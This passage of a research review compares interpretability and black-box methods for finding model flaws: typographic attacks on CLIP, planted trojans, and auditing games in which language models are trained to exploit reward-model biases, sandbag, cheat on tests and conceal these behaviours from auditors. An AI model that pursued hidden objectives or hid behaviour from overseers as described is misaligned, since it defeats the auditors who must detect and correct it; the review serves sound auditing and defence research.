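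Somebody who knew only that CLIP reads text might have thought of these attacks. The article introduces them by remarking on how strongly the neurons react to text, which suggests that the idea came from the neurons. But according to its notes on who did what, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read, and he proposed the attacks when the team discovered that CLIP was using text to classify images. Anyone could establish that behaviour by photographing an apple with a label on it. It is unclear from the notes whether the team discovered it by looking at neurons or at outputs.

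An outsider would very likely have tried writing "pizza" on a picture of a dog. They could also have drawn each of the 30,000 most common English words on a blank background and checked which class CLIP chose. This would have taken only 30,000 runs and probably turned up "trash" and "meow". The researchers did something very similar to interpret the neurons, drawing English words as images and noting which ones excited each neuron most. The dollar signs are harder to guess. A search through class names would never have included them, and a search through common words would have needed a list that also included symbols.

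Outsiders took up the attack within weeks and varied it by trial and error. *Reading Isn't Believing* (Noever and Noever, 2021) tried different sizes, fonts, spellings and positions. The model classified an apple labelled "beetle" as a bee, because "beetle" wasn't among the available classes and "bee" was the closest. Small text reduced the model's confidence without changing its answer, and in one case black letters worked where red letters failed. Noever and Noever didn't need to examine any neurons, but they had read about the attack first, so their success doesn't show that they would have invented it. *Pixels still beat text* pasted the correct class name, handwritten, onto each CIFAR-10 test image. CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%, which shows how heavily it relied on the writing.

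These results are several years old, but newer models share the weakness. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) published SCAM, a benchmark for testing vision-language models. It pairs photographs of real written labels with copies that have the writing removed, so that testers can isolate the writing's effect. *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025) returns to CLIP's internals, training simple classifiers on each layer's activations to find which parts of the model process the text. This information is more useful to defenders than to attackers, who only need to write a label by hand.

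### A comparison with and without the neurons

Later work on CLIP comes closer to a fair test of whether studying neurons helps in designing attacks. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, as the shark and baseball detector did. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, used these overlaps to mass-produce images that CLIP misclassifies.

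Gandelsman and colleagues first had to work out what each neuron contributes. Ablating a neuron shows little because other neurons compensate, much as the backup heads in GPT-2 took over when Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers. They instead calculated how much each neuron adds to the output through the attention heads in later layers, which they call its second-order effect. Each neuron's effect lies mostly along one direction. CLIP represents text and images in the same space, so they could describe that direction as a weighted sum of a few words.

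Suppose the attacker wants pictures of dogs that CLIP classifies as deer. If $v$ is the difference between CLIP's representations of "deer" and "dog", and $r_n$ is the direction of neuron $n$, then the neurons that matter most are those with the largest $|\langle v, r_n\rangle|$. The method picks 100 of these, and scores each word $j$ by

$$w_j=\sum_{n}\gamma_{j,n}\,\langle v,r_n\rangle,$$

where $\gamma_{j,n}$ is the weight of word $j$ in the description of neuron $n$. A word with a high score shares neurons with "deer", even if it has nothing to do with deer. A language model then writes descriptions of scenes that contain a dog and some of the 25 highest-scoring words, and an image generator draws them. The researchers removed any pictures that actually showed a deer or lacked a dog.

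They repeated the process with other ways of choosing the words. One used 100 neurons picked at random, one measured neurons by ablation, and one ignored neurons altogether and took the words whose representations were most similar to $v$. The table gives the average number of pictures out of 100 that fooled CLIP:

| Picture and wrong label | Random neurons | Neurons measured by ablation | Similar words, no neurons | Second-order effects |
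|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse as automobile | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| Dog as deer | 0.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| Bird as frog | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Ship as truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Ship as automobile | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

The words chosen from second-order effects did best in every row, and they were the only ones that worked for ships and trucks. Their advantage for birds and frogs is within the variation between repeated runs. On average over the five tasks, these words fooled CLIP four to five times as often as the words chosen without neurons.

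This is unusually good evidence that knowledge of neurons can help, because only the source of the words changed, while the generator, the language model and the number of pictures stayed the same. Interpreting the neurons also takes little effort, because software does it. For dogs and deer, finding one failure takes about four pictures with knowledge of the neurons and 30 without. Once the software exists, generating the 26 extra pictures could easily take longer than analysing the neurons.

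The baseline without neurons was fairly weak, though, because it used words chosen in advance and didn't adjust them based on the results. An attacker who saw only CLIP's scores could generate images of dogs in a hundred settings, note which came closest to "deer", and try more like those. Gandelsman and colleagues didn't compare their method with such a search, or with a gradient attack through the generator like the one that linked bees to traffic lights. They also used individual neurons and their overlaps, not a circuit that explains how CLIP tells a dog from a deer.

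They suggest using attacks like theirs to evaluate interpretability methods, since understanding a model better should lead to better attacks. In the table's two neuron columns, for example, both methods are meant to describe what a neuron does, but one predicts CLIP's mistakes much better.

### Twelve planted triggers

Casper and colleagues had similarly argued that interpretability tools should be judged by the flaws they uncover. Few tools had found a previously unknown bug, and many only explain how a network handles images the user already has. These tools can't reveal failures that those images don't trigger, and the user could find the rest by checking the network's outputs.

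With natural flaws, nobody knows whether a tool has found the right explanation. In their 2023 benchmark, Casper and colleagues therefore planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, by changing the labels of a small share of its training images:

| Kind of trigger | Example | Success rate of the four triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the image | A smiley face turns anything into a bullfrog | 92.0–98.0% |
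| Style applied to the whole image | A jellybean texture turns a piggy bank into a ruler | 82.0–100% |
| Object that occurs naturally in the image | A fork turns anything into a cicada | 30.8–42.8% |

They first tested 16 attribution tools, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the network's answer. To make the test easier, they used images that already contained a patch trigger, and measured how well the highlighted area matched the patch. Most of the tools struggled to beat the baseline, an edge detector that marks outlines in the image and uses no information about the network.

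Occlusion was the only tool that consistently beat the edge detector. It covers one part of the image at a time and records how the answer changes, so it needs only the network's outputs. Five other tools did slightly better than the edge detector on average, and four of them also work by changing the input and observing the output. Access to the weights doesn't seem to have helped here, since five of the six tools that don't use gradients beat the edge detector on average, compared with one of the ten that do.

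The second test was harder, because the tools had no images with the trigger. Nine synthesis tools had to generate pictures of whatever would produce the wrong label. Casper and colleagues showed the ten best pictures from each tool to 100 people, who had to pick the trigger from eight options. Guessing would give 12.5%. The best method reached 49%, averaged over the 12 trojans. If everybody who didn't recognise the trigger guessed at random, about 42% of answers came from real recognition:

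$$\frac{0.49-0.125}{1-0.125}\approx0.42.$$

The best methods included SNAFUE, the two that optimised a patch through an image generator, and one that visualised the output neuron for the wrong label. Of the existing methods, the 2022 generator attack did best on average. Showing people the pictures from all nine tools at once gave the highest score overall, but the improvement was too small to rule out chance. None of the tools helped people recognise the style triggers.

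Two of the nine tools drew pictures of what individual inner neurons respond to. They used the ten neurons in the last layer before the output that raised the wrong label's score most. These pictures helped people less than pictures drawn for the output neuron. Casper and colleagues think that the network recognises a trigger through a pattern across several neurons, so no single neuron shows it clearly, and that many of the neurons respond to things unrelated to the trigger.

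This result weakens the case for finding flaws by inspecting neurons, but it covers only neurons inspected one at a time. Nobody submitted a circuit analysis tracing how a fork leads to "cicada". The benchmark also favours attack methods, because a tool scores well for producing a recognisable trigger, whether or not it explains how the network works. The generator method, for example, is a gradient attack that produces clear images.

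A black-box search would have been a useful addition. The tools were given the wrong label and had to find the trigger. A tester with the same information could run 20 photographs of each of 1,000 everyday objects through the network and look at the ones it labels "cicada". At a success rate of 30.8%, the probability that at least two of the 20 fork photographs would get that label is above 99%. The same 20,000 runs could be used to search for the trigger of every other trojan of this kind.

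Some of the patches would take longer to find. The green star works only on pictures of wallets, so a tester might have to try every combination of 1,000 patches and 1,000 classes. These triggers nearly always succeed, so one try for each combination should be enough, and a million runs is a modest number for a network of this size. The styles would be harder to find, because it is less obvious how to list the possibilities.

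### The 2024 competition

Casper and colleagues invited others to beat the 49%, and revealed that the same network contained four more trojans whose triggers they had kept secret. In *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report the results. Yun and colleagues set a new record with an improved version of one of the generator methods. For the secret triggers, contestants knew only the wrong labels and could use any means they liked:

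| Entry | How it works | Secret triggers found |
|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Trains a generator to draw patches that cause the error | 4 of 4 |
| TextCAVs | Measures how sensitive the network is to concepts given as words | 4 of 4 |
| FEUD | Reconstructs the trigger, describes it in words and redraws it | 3 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation | Draws varied images that excite the output neuron | 3 of 4 |
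| SNAFUE | Searches natural images for ones similar to synthetic patches | 1 of 4 |

TextCAVs had the best result of any representation-level method in this contest. It converts the name of a concept, such as "carrot", into a direction in the network's activations, using a simple mapping from CLIP's representations. It then uses the gradient to calculate how much a small step in that direction would raise the score of the wrong label. The user can test a new concept immediately, without collecting pictures.

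The two entries that found all four triggers both compared the network with a clean one that had no trojans. TextCAVs looked for concepts that affected the trojaned network but not the clean one, which removes thousands of ordinary associations. Somebody looking for a natural flaw has no clean copy to compare with. A tester who does have one may not need the network's internals, since running both networks on many photographs and looking for disagreements could reveal a trigger like these. Only a carefully constructed backdoor, like the cryptographic ones described earlier, would prevent this.

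For the label "punching bag", the SNAFUE entry guessed boxing gloves, but the planted trigger was a potted plant. Boxing gloves and punching bags often appear together, so the method may well have found a real association that nobody planted. The benchmark counts this as a failure, even though a developer might want to know about it. Prototype Generation reports a similar problem, in which the network's strong natural features tended to hide subtler ones such as trojans.

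By the end of the competition, at least one tool had helped people recognise each patch and each natural object, but none had helped them recognise the styles.

### Searching for the trigger or inspecting the weights

The largest body of evidence on planted triggers comes from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It began in 2020 and added a second phase in 2022, covering image classifiers, language models, programs that learn by trial and error, and cybersecurity software. Unlike in the 2023 benchmark, the main task was to decide whether a trained model contained a trojan. Teams did not necessarily have to show a person what the trigger was.

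Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report, describe two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters and never runs the model on an input. Trigger inversion works backwards from the bad behaviour to an input that causes it. In its basic form for images, it looks for a mask $m$ and a pattern $\Delta$ that turn any image $x$ into the wrong label $t$:

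$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_x L\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta),\,t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1.$$

Here $f$ is the model, $L$ is its error when $t$ is the desired answer, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The last term keeps the mask small. We can repeat this for every label, and if one label needs a much smaller mask than the others, the model probably has a trojan. For most images this is a gradient attack with the added requirement that one small change work on all of them.

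Trigger inversion was arguably more successful in the programme's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew larger, but it required far more computation. Weight analysis was fast and did best on small models when the team had other models, both clean and trojaned, for reference. Its performance fell sharply on large, complex models, where the traces of a trojan were too faint to distinguish from ordinary variation.

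This suggests that searching for a bad input with gradients works better on large models than inspecting the weights does. It is little evidence about circuits, however, because the teams analysed the weights statistically, which can flag a model as unusual without explaining how it computes anything. Trigger inversion also didn't have to produce anything a person could recognise. TABOR, an early trigger inversion method, was among the least helpful tools in the 2023 benchmark, where people had to identify the trigger from the pictures a tool produced.

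Neither approach carried over easily to new kinds of model. Reese and colleagues say that techniques that work well on images often fail on language, and that the teams had to adapt their methods substantially each time the programme moved to a new domain. They consider large language models an unsolved problem because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. Later audits of language models with planted behaviours used different methods.

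### How planted flaws differ from natural ones

A network may learn a planted trigger more strongly than most of its natural mistakes. Casper and colleagues warn that finding trojans may therefore be much easier than ordinary debugging. Training on hundreds of images that all pair one object with one wrong label teaches the network a consistent rule. The baseball, by contrast, changed how the network classified grey whales only because one detector happened to respond to both baseballs and sharks.

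How often a trigger works is a poor guide to how easy it is to find. The elephant-skin style worked on 100% of images, but no tool could help people recognise it. The secret chair worked on only 17.6%, and four of the five entries identified it. Being a single object that a tool could draw and a person could name seems to have mattered more. The designers chose triggers that the public would recognise, so tools that produce recognisable objects had an advantage they might not have with natural flaws. For instance, parallel lines cause one network to classify an image as a spatula, and a person looking at the pictures might not realise that the lines are what matters.

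The searchers in these tests also had more information than a developer would. In the 2023 benchmark, people chose from eight options that included the right one, and every tool was given the wrong label to investigate. A developer checking an ordinary classifier has to consider 1,000 labels without knowing whether any has a hidden trigger. A tool that needs the wrong label as input has to run once for each label, while a black-box tester who feeds in photographs sees any wrong label the classifier gives.

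There is no sharp line between planted and natural flaws. Reese and colleagues found that models often pick up shortcuts during ordinary training, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds, and that an attacker may be able to exploit these just like a planted trigger. Some of the programme's methods can help find and fix them. But a method that flags a model because one small change produces the same wrong label on every image may also flag a model with such a shortcut. That model would be vulnerable, but it would be a mistake to conclude that somebody had tampered with it.

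## Audits of language models with planted behaviours

In the tests with image classifiers, people looking for a planted trigger already knew which wrong label it caused. Auditors of language models usually know less. They have to find out whether the model does anything its developers wouldn't want. This resembles an attacker's search for hidden failures, but one failing input isn't enough, because auditors have to describe the behaviour in general. Researchers can test auditors by training a known behaviour into a model, as with the trojans, and can then give them different kinds of access to the same model.

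### A game with four teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The researchers first trained the model on invented research documents about reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. According to the documents, reward models have 52 odd biases, such as rating recipes more highly if they include chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

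The three teams that found the objective had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send prompts and read the answers. Access to the model's internals may not explain the difference, because anyone with the training data could search it for documents that describe the biases outright. The data also helped the interpretability work, since Marks and colleagues had trained their sparse autoencoder on the same documents, as Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

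The model's outputs could contain clues, even though the fourth team failed. Marks and colleagues also had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and 1.2% of samples revealed something about the biases. When they had it continue a passage about "the assistant" in the third person, 11.4% did. Ten samples of that kind would give a tester a 70% chance of at least one clue, provided the tester thought of the method and had the access to use it.

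In July 2025 Anthropic reported how well AI agents played the same game. Its investigator agent could chat with the model, search the training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. In one example, the agent suspected from the interpretability tools that the model recommended bottled water too often, and then confirmed it. A single agent won 13% of the time and often fixated on its early ideas. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the win rate to 42%. Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the data search were both key to winning. Because it had also used this game to develop the agent, the results may not carry over to other models.

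Another of Anthropic's agents simply held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. It found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted in other test models, though a person had to review the transcripts.

### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

Testing on one model provides little evidence for ranking tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in most conversations. Others depend on the context, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, or expressing scepticism about AI regulation when specific legislation comes up.

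Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. At this stage the models often confessed, meaning they described the hidden behaviour in response to an unrelated prompt. The researchers put the rate at about 51% of test prompts for document-trained models and 9% for conversation-trained ones.

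The researchers then trained the models not to confess. In the milder method, the models learned to imitate answers rewritten without the confessions. The stronger method also used the original confessions as examples to avoid. Each behaviour has four versions, because there were two ways of planting it and two of concealing it.

An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated each of the 56 models. In all 13 configurations the agent could chat with the model and set its instructions, and in 12 of them it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times per model in each configuration, so each configuration's overall success rate comes from 896 runs.

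Several tools change how the agent gets text from the model. With prefilling, the agent writes the opening words of the model's reply. With user sampling, the model writes the user's message, and with text completion, it continues plain text that isn't formatted as a chat. The researchers also built versions of these three tools in which a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, following a hint if the agent gives one, and returns all the results together.

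The interpretability tools include sparse autoencoders, which list the features active in the model, and the logit lens, which turns activations from a middle layer into predictions of the next word. Another tool, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Steering changes the activations by adding a direction associated with either honest answers or prefilled confessions.

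| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion with varied prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Interpretability tools other than honesty steering (average of four) | 38–39% |
| None, only chat | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling without the second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated red-teaming program | 30.9% |
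| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The 38–39% figure follows from the averages Sheshadri and colleagues report for each type of model, though they don't give it directly. The five interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the milder concealment training. They made almost no difference on conversation-trained models with the same concealment training, and they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger concealment training.

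This is surprising because the researchers had trained the models to resist prompts and prefills that might reveal the planted behaviours, not to hide anything in their activations. Tools that read activations should have lost less of their value than tools that rely on prompting.

The best black-box tool, text completion with varied prompts, also did much better on easier targets. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the milder concealment training and 82.6% with the stronger, but averaged only about 31% on conversation-trained models. Part of its success comes from how the researchers planted the behaviours, because they trained the first group to continue documents about their own behaviour, which is also the task in text completion. On conversation-trained models with the stronger concealment training, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none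 beat it by more than 2.1 points.

In a few cases, a tool made a large difference that is not visible in the overall averages. With only chat, the agent discovered a document-trained model's scepticism about AI regulation in one of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder revealed internal features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in eight runs. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle, and in 15 with each of two black-box methods, prefilling and text completion with varied prompts.

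No interpretability tool helped the agent identify the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers. When the agent used user sampling with varied prompts, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated such users and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

The comparison isn't quite even, because the sparse autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle all used activations from the same 50 general prompts, while the winning tools tried many situations and could follow up on hints. Without a second model to vary the prompts, the three black-box tools were no better than chat, so varying the prompts seems to have mattered more than the choice of sampling method. A behaviour that appears only around Anthropic researchers may barely show up in activations from general questions, and a sparse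 autoencoder might do better if a second model chose its prompts too.

### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. They gave a language model the true behaviour and a piece of a tool's output, and asked whether that output would point an investigator towards the behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but didn't improve the agent's success rate. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

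The agent often failed to use a good tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. The agent with the plain version succeeded only about 15% of the time on document-trained behaviours that the version with varied prompts reliably revealed. When prefilling, the agent often chose opening words that the model would probably have produced anyway.

A tool could also distract the agent. Petri's standard scenarios are largely about opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, which few of the planted behaviours involve. Agents that read Petri's reports questioned the model about a third as often as agents with only chat, and half of these agents used their questions to test ideas from the reports, such as self-preservation. They recognised excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents with only chat, but they recognised concern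 for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. Honesty steering often made models report faults they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads.

The agent didn't always form the right hypothesis from good evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected answers to the test cases. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which are clearly relevant once the behaviour is known. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. It made a similar mistake with black-box evidence when Petri's reports described a model's growing enthusiasm over a conversation and the agent interpreted this as flattery.

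Recognising a clue in hindsight is much easier than forming the right hypothesis from it, as with the repeated name in GPT-2. *NLA verbalizations on AuditBench Llama 70B* describes a similar pattern for a tool that turns activations into text. The texts still contained strong evidence of the behaviour after both kinds of concealment training, but after the stronger kind a model could almost never guess the behaviour from them in a single step. The tool helped with some behaviours that appear only in specific contexts, raising success from 0 to 34% for a model that introduces exploitable flaws into reward functions.

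A more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 might use these tools better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect how the tools are packaged to matter less as agents improve. Until someone tests a more capable agent, the low scores of interpretability tools measure only how much they helped Haiku 4.5, and the tools may contain information it did not use.

### Why the two tests disagree

Access to training data probably explains much of the difference. It was one of the two things Anthropic's agents needed most in the 2025 game, and the AuditBench agent didn't have it. A sparse autoencoder trained on the documents that describe the biases also partly substitutes for searching those documents. Outside attackers rarely have the training data or such an autoencoder, so the game's results apply better to developers auditing their own models.

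The two tests also required different answers. An AuditBench agent only has to describe one behaviour, so seeing it in a reply can be enough. In the game, auditors had to find the common cause of many habits. A tester might notice that the model adds chocolate to unlikely recipes and needless decimal places to numbers, but neither habit reveals that the model is exploiting reward models.

The model's internals may show the connection more clearly. In an openly available copy of the game's model, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues found a feature that was active on the invented documents and also when the model gave a country's population in parentheses, used needless decimals, recommended films or encouraged people to vote. They used a sparse autoencoder trained on the original Llama model, so its training didn't include those documents. But they don't know whether the feature would have helped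 an auditor. In the original model, it is active mostly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry and machine learning, so looking up its usual meaning would have given an auditor only a vague hint.

Before the copy was trained not to confess its objective, having it write the user's message or continue a passage about the assistant revealed that objective. After the training, these methods almost never worked. But on AuditBench's document-trained models, text completion with varied prompts worked well even after the stronger concealment training. A black-box method's success therefore depends partly on how well the model's trainers anticipated it.

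The investigators also differed, since the 2025 game used teams of people who could think about an odd result and return to it later, while AuditBench used an agent that stopped after 25,000 tokens. Anthropic warns that its agents sometimes struggle in ways people wouldn't, for instance by losing track of a long investigation. This limits what their results show about the tools that would help human auditors.

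Prompting doesn't always work for human auditors, either. In another 2025 game, Taylor and colleagues asked auditors with black-box access to distinguish models that deliberately underperform on certain tests from ordinary ones. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that the auditing team classified only one of the five models correctly, where two were deliberate underperformers and three were ordinary.

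### Secrets that a model uses but denies

An auditor may want to discover a fact that a model uses but has learned not to state. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model with such secrets. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. Another follows instructions written in Base64, a code that represents text as letters and digits, but won't reveal their contents. The third answers questions as if it knows the user's gender but denies knowing it.

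A smaller language model acted as auditor. For each guess, it received a single exchange and the output of one tool. When the prompts asked for the secret directly, prefilling the reply with words such as "My secret is:" let the auditor guess correctly more than 90% of the time in both the coded-instruction and user-gender settings. Having the audited model write the user's message worked about as well. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also helped in these settings, but less.

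The researchers suggest that the results were weaker because a model can refuse to reveal its secret without using the secret to compute the refusal. Its activations may then not contain the secret. Interpretability tools helped more with ordinary prompts, where the model needed the secret to answer. As a control, the researchers extracted the same information from the original model, before it was trained to have the secret. This didn't help, except slightly with the coded instructions, some of which the original model could already decode.

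None of the tools worked well for uncovering the secret word when the auditor asked for it directly. An earlier draft had reported that interpretability tools were very effective in this setting. Cywiński and colleagues later concluded that they had trained the model too narrowly, using almost nothing but conversations about its secret, which left unrealistically strong traces in its activations. When they retrained it with ten times as many unrelated conversations as secret-related ones, the interpretability tools' large advantage disappeared.

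Planted behaviours can make both interpretability and black-box methods look better than they would on natural behaviours, as they did for text completion, a black-box method, in AuditBench. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tests similar methods without planting behaviours, using models that already withhold politically sensitive information, for example about the treatment of Falun Gong detainees.

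### Comparing a model with its original

Developers who retrain a model usually still have the previous version. An auditor can compare the two versions' outputs or weights to help identify what changed.

Kocher and colleagues use only outputs. They run both models on ordinary web text and compute how much the retrained model's score for each possible next token $v$ exceeds the original's:

$$\Delta^v(x)=\ell^v_{\text{new}}(x)-\ell^v_{\text{old}}(x).$$

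The method counts how often each token is among the 100 whose scores rose most at a given position. With the suggested settings of 1,000 texts and 30 positions per text, this takes only 2,000 short runs. The texts don't need to trigger the hidden behaviour, because training on a subject tends to raise the scores of related words even where they don't fit.

The researchers applied this method to the open copy of the game's model, where simpler black-box methods had failed. The top tokens included "AI", "Kotlin" (a programming language), "chocolate" and the names of several chemical elements. The researchers matched such tokens to at least a third of the 52 biases. The tokens depended on the text used. Spanish and multilingual text brought up colour words, which fit a bias about answers in Spanish.

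Some of these matches are easier to make if you already know the list of biases. "Chocolate" is a strong clue, but an auditor could hardly infer from "Tech" that the model urges people to follow technological progress. Kocher and colleagues didn't test whether auditors could win the game this way. In tests on other retrained models, they gave an AI agent either their tokens or the output of a method based on activation differences. The agent identified the subject of the retraining more accurately with the tokens, including when the training data contained twice as much unrelated text as relevant text.

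Another approach amplifies the differences while the model writes. In Goodfire's *Model diff amplification*, the score for each token becomes

$$\ell_{\text{new}}+\alpha(\ell_{\text{new}}-\ell_{\text{old}}).$$

If retraining raised a token's probability from one in a million to one in 10,000, amplification with $\alpha=1$ would raise it about another 100-fold, to roughly one in 100. An auditor would then see the token after around 100 samples instead of 10,000.

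*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compares a method of this kind with one based on weights. The weight-based method takes the matrix of changes that retraining made to a layer and splits it into simple parts, ordered by size:

$$\Delta W=\sigma_1u_1v_1^\top+\sigma_2u_2v_2^\top+\cdots$$

*SVD on weight differences for model auditing* keeps only the largest part of the weight difference, $\sigma_1u_1v_1^\top$, adds it to the original model and asks the resulting model about its hidden behaviour. The hope is that the largest part contains the planted behaviour and the smaller parts contain the effects of training the model not to confess it. The paper acknowledges that nobody has verified this.

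The weight-based method succeeded on 85% to 98% of AuditBench's document-trained models but only 18% to 38% of the conversation-trained ones. These figures aren't comparable with the AuditBench agent's, because GPT-5 did the guessing and the method needs the original model. The method also relies on each model having a single hidden behaviour. On a model with the game's 52 biases, keeping one part revealed no biases, and keeping two or three parts revealed three biases.

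The output-based method, which uses the models' token scores, matched the weight-based one on AuditBench. It also worked without the original model, when the auditor compared the retrained model with a reference instructed to behave safely. A commercial service that returns only finished text would not provide token scores, so an outside attacker might not be able to use either method.

A language model can also read the two models' answers and describe how they differ. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that this did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, and usually found more abstract differences in behaviour. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes agents that beat ordinary single-model auditors when the change was subtle. But comparing outputs can also mislead. On a model with a secret behaviour, the agents found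 real differences from the original but missed the planted one. The post attributes this to how the model was made, since planting one behaviour can change others.

An auditor can use a model's weights without interpreting them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) retrains between 3% and 25% of a model's parameters on a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form then shows it more strongly than one that doesn't. This difference distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they were made from. Retraining too many parameters removes the difference, presumably because any model can then learn the behaviour from scratch. The auditor also has to suspect the behaviour beforehand, and the AuditBench agent often didn't.

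### Features and directions, but no circuits

None of the successful tools in these audits used a circuit. The interpretability tools worked with features, directions or activations translated into words. The weight-based comparison isolates part of what retraining changed but does not show how that part produces the behaviour. The closest thing to a shared mechanism was the feature active across many of the game's biases, but nobody traced what activates it or how it affects the answers.

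Circuit tracing is hard to use at the start of an audit because researchers usually choose a behaviour before they trace its circuit, and an auditor doesn't yet know which behaviour to choose. Once a feature or a strange answer suggests one, a circuit might reveal other situations that trigger it, but these audits end when the auditor names the behaviour. They therefore test whether internal information helps somebody form a first suspicion, not whether knowing the detailed mechanism would help an attacker who already suspects a particular behaviour.

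## Direct comparisons of attacks on game agents, classifiers and chat models

Unlike an auditor, an attacker usually knows which behaviour they want from a model. This makes attacks easier to compare than audits, because researchers can give attackers with different information the same target and goal, then count their successes. Several studies have done this, but none has given equal budgets to three teams working from outputs, gradients and a circuit respectively.

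### An opponent that sees the agent's activations

A program that learns a game by trial and error can have weaknesses that only an unusual opponent exposes. Researchers look for them by training an adversary to beat the target program. The adversary can't simply follow gradients, because the score depends on the rules of the game as well as on the target's network. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) tested whether an adversary does better when it can observe the target's internal state.

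The game was simulated football, with each program controlling a team of eleven. The researchers trained 20 targets and tested four kinds of adversary against them. The black-box adversary could observe only the pitch. The other three also received data from the target: one got the probability of each possible move and the target's estimate of how well it was doing, another got the activations in the last layer before the output, and the third got all of these. All three did better than the black-box adversary. The two that received activations did best, scoring as well after 5 million training steps as the black-box adversary did after 50 million.

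The adversary learned by trial and error how to use these activations, and nobody interpreted them, so the result shows the value of access rather than understanding. The adversary also keeps this access while it plays, so it can respond to a move the target is about to make. It may therefore win without finding a weakness that an opponent without access could exploit. Training a player without access to imitate the adversary, and seeing whether that player still wins, would be one way to check.

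The benefit was smaller for language models. The researchers trained 18 adversaries to make GPT-2 small write toxic text, and half of them could see the model's activations. That half learned faster, but both halves did about equally well by the end. All 18 adversaries, including those that couldn't see the activations, worked by altering them, so none of these attacks could be typed in as a prompt. The researchers also used informed adversaries to try to make a simulated running robot more robust, but found no clear improvement over uninformed ones.

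### A tool for people searching by hand

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) measured the time people spend searching for attacks, which most comparisons leave out. The team, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, trained a classifier to detect when a new sentence in a story describes an injury to a character. They then paid contractors to write injuries that the classifier would miss.

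Some contractors had a tool with two functions. When they clicked on a word, it listed plausible replacements, sorted by how much each one lowered the classifier's injury score. It also used the gradient to highlight the words that most affected the score. The researchers timed contractors with and without the tool, against the original classifier and against one they had retrained on earlier failures:

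| Classifier | Average time per failure without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Retrained on earlier failures | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

The tool reduced the time needed to find a failure by 35% for the original classifier and 41% for the retrained one. The saving grew from 7 to 18 minutes per failure, as we would expect if the tool helps more when failures are harder to find. The 44-minute figure for the retrained classifier without the tool is quite uncertain (95% confidence interval 31 to 67 minutes).

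The results don't show how much of the saving came from the gradient. Sorting replacement words requires only the classifier's scores, and when Yoo and colleagues compared ways of ranking words, using model outputs usually worked at least as well as using gradients. The suggested replacements might therefore account for most of the saving. A third group of contractors, given the suggestions but no highlighting, would have settled this.

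Ziegler and colleagues produced more blatant failures with the tool than the contractors did, partly because they followed different rules of thumb. Neither of the tool's two functions provides such rules, because neither explains how the classifier produces its output.

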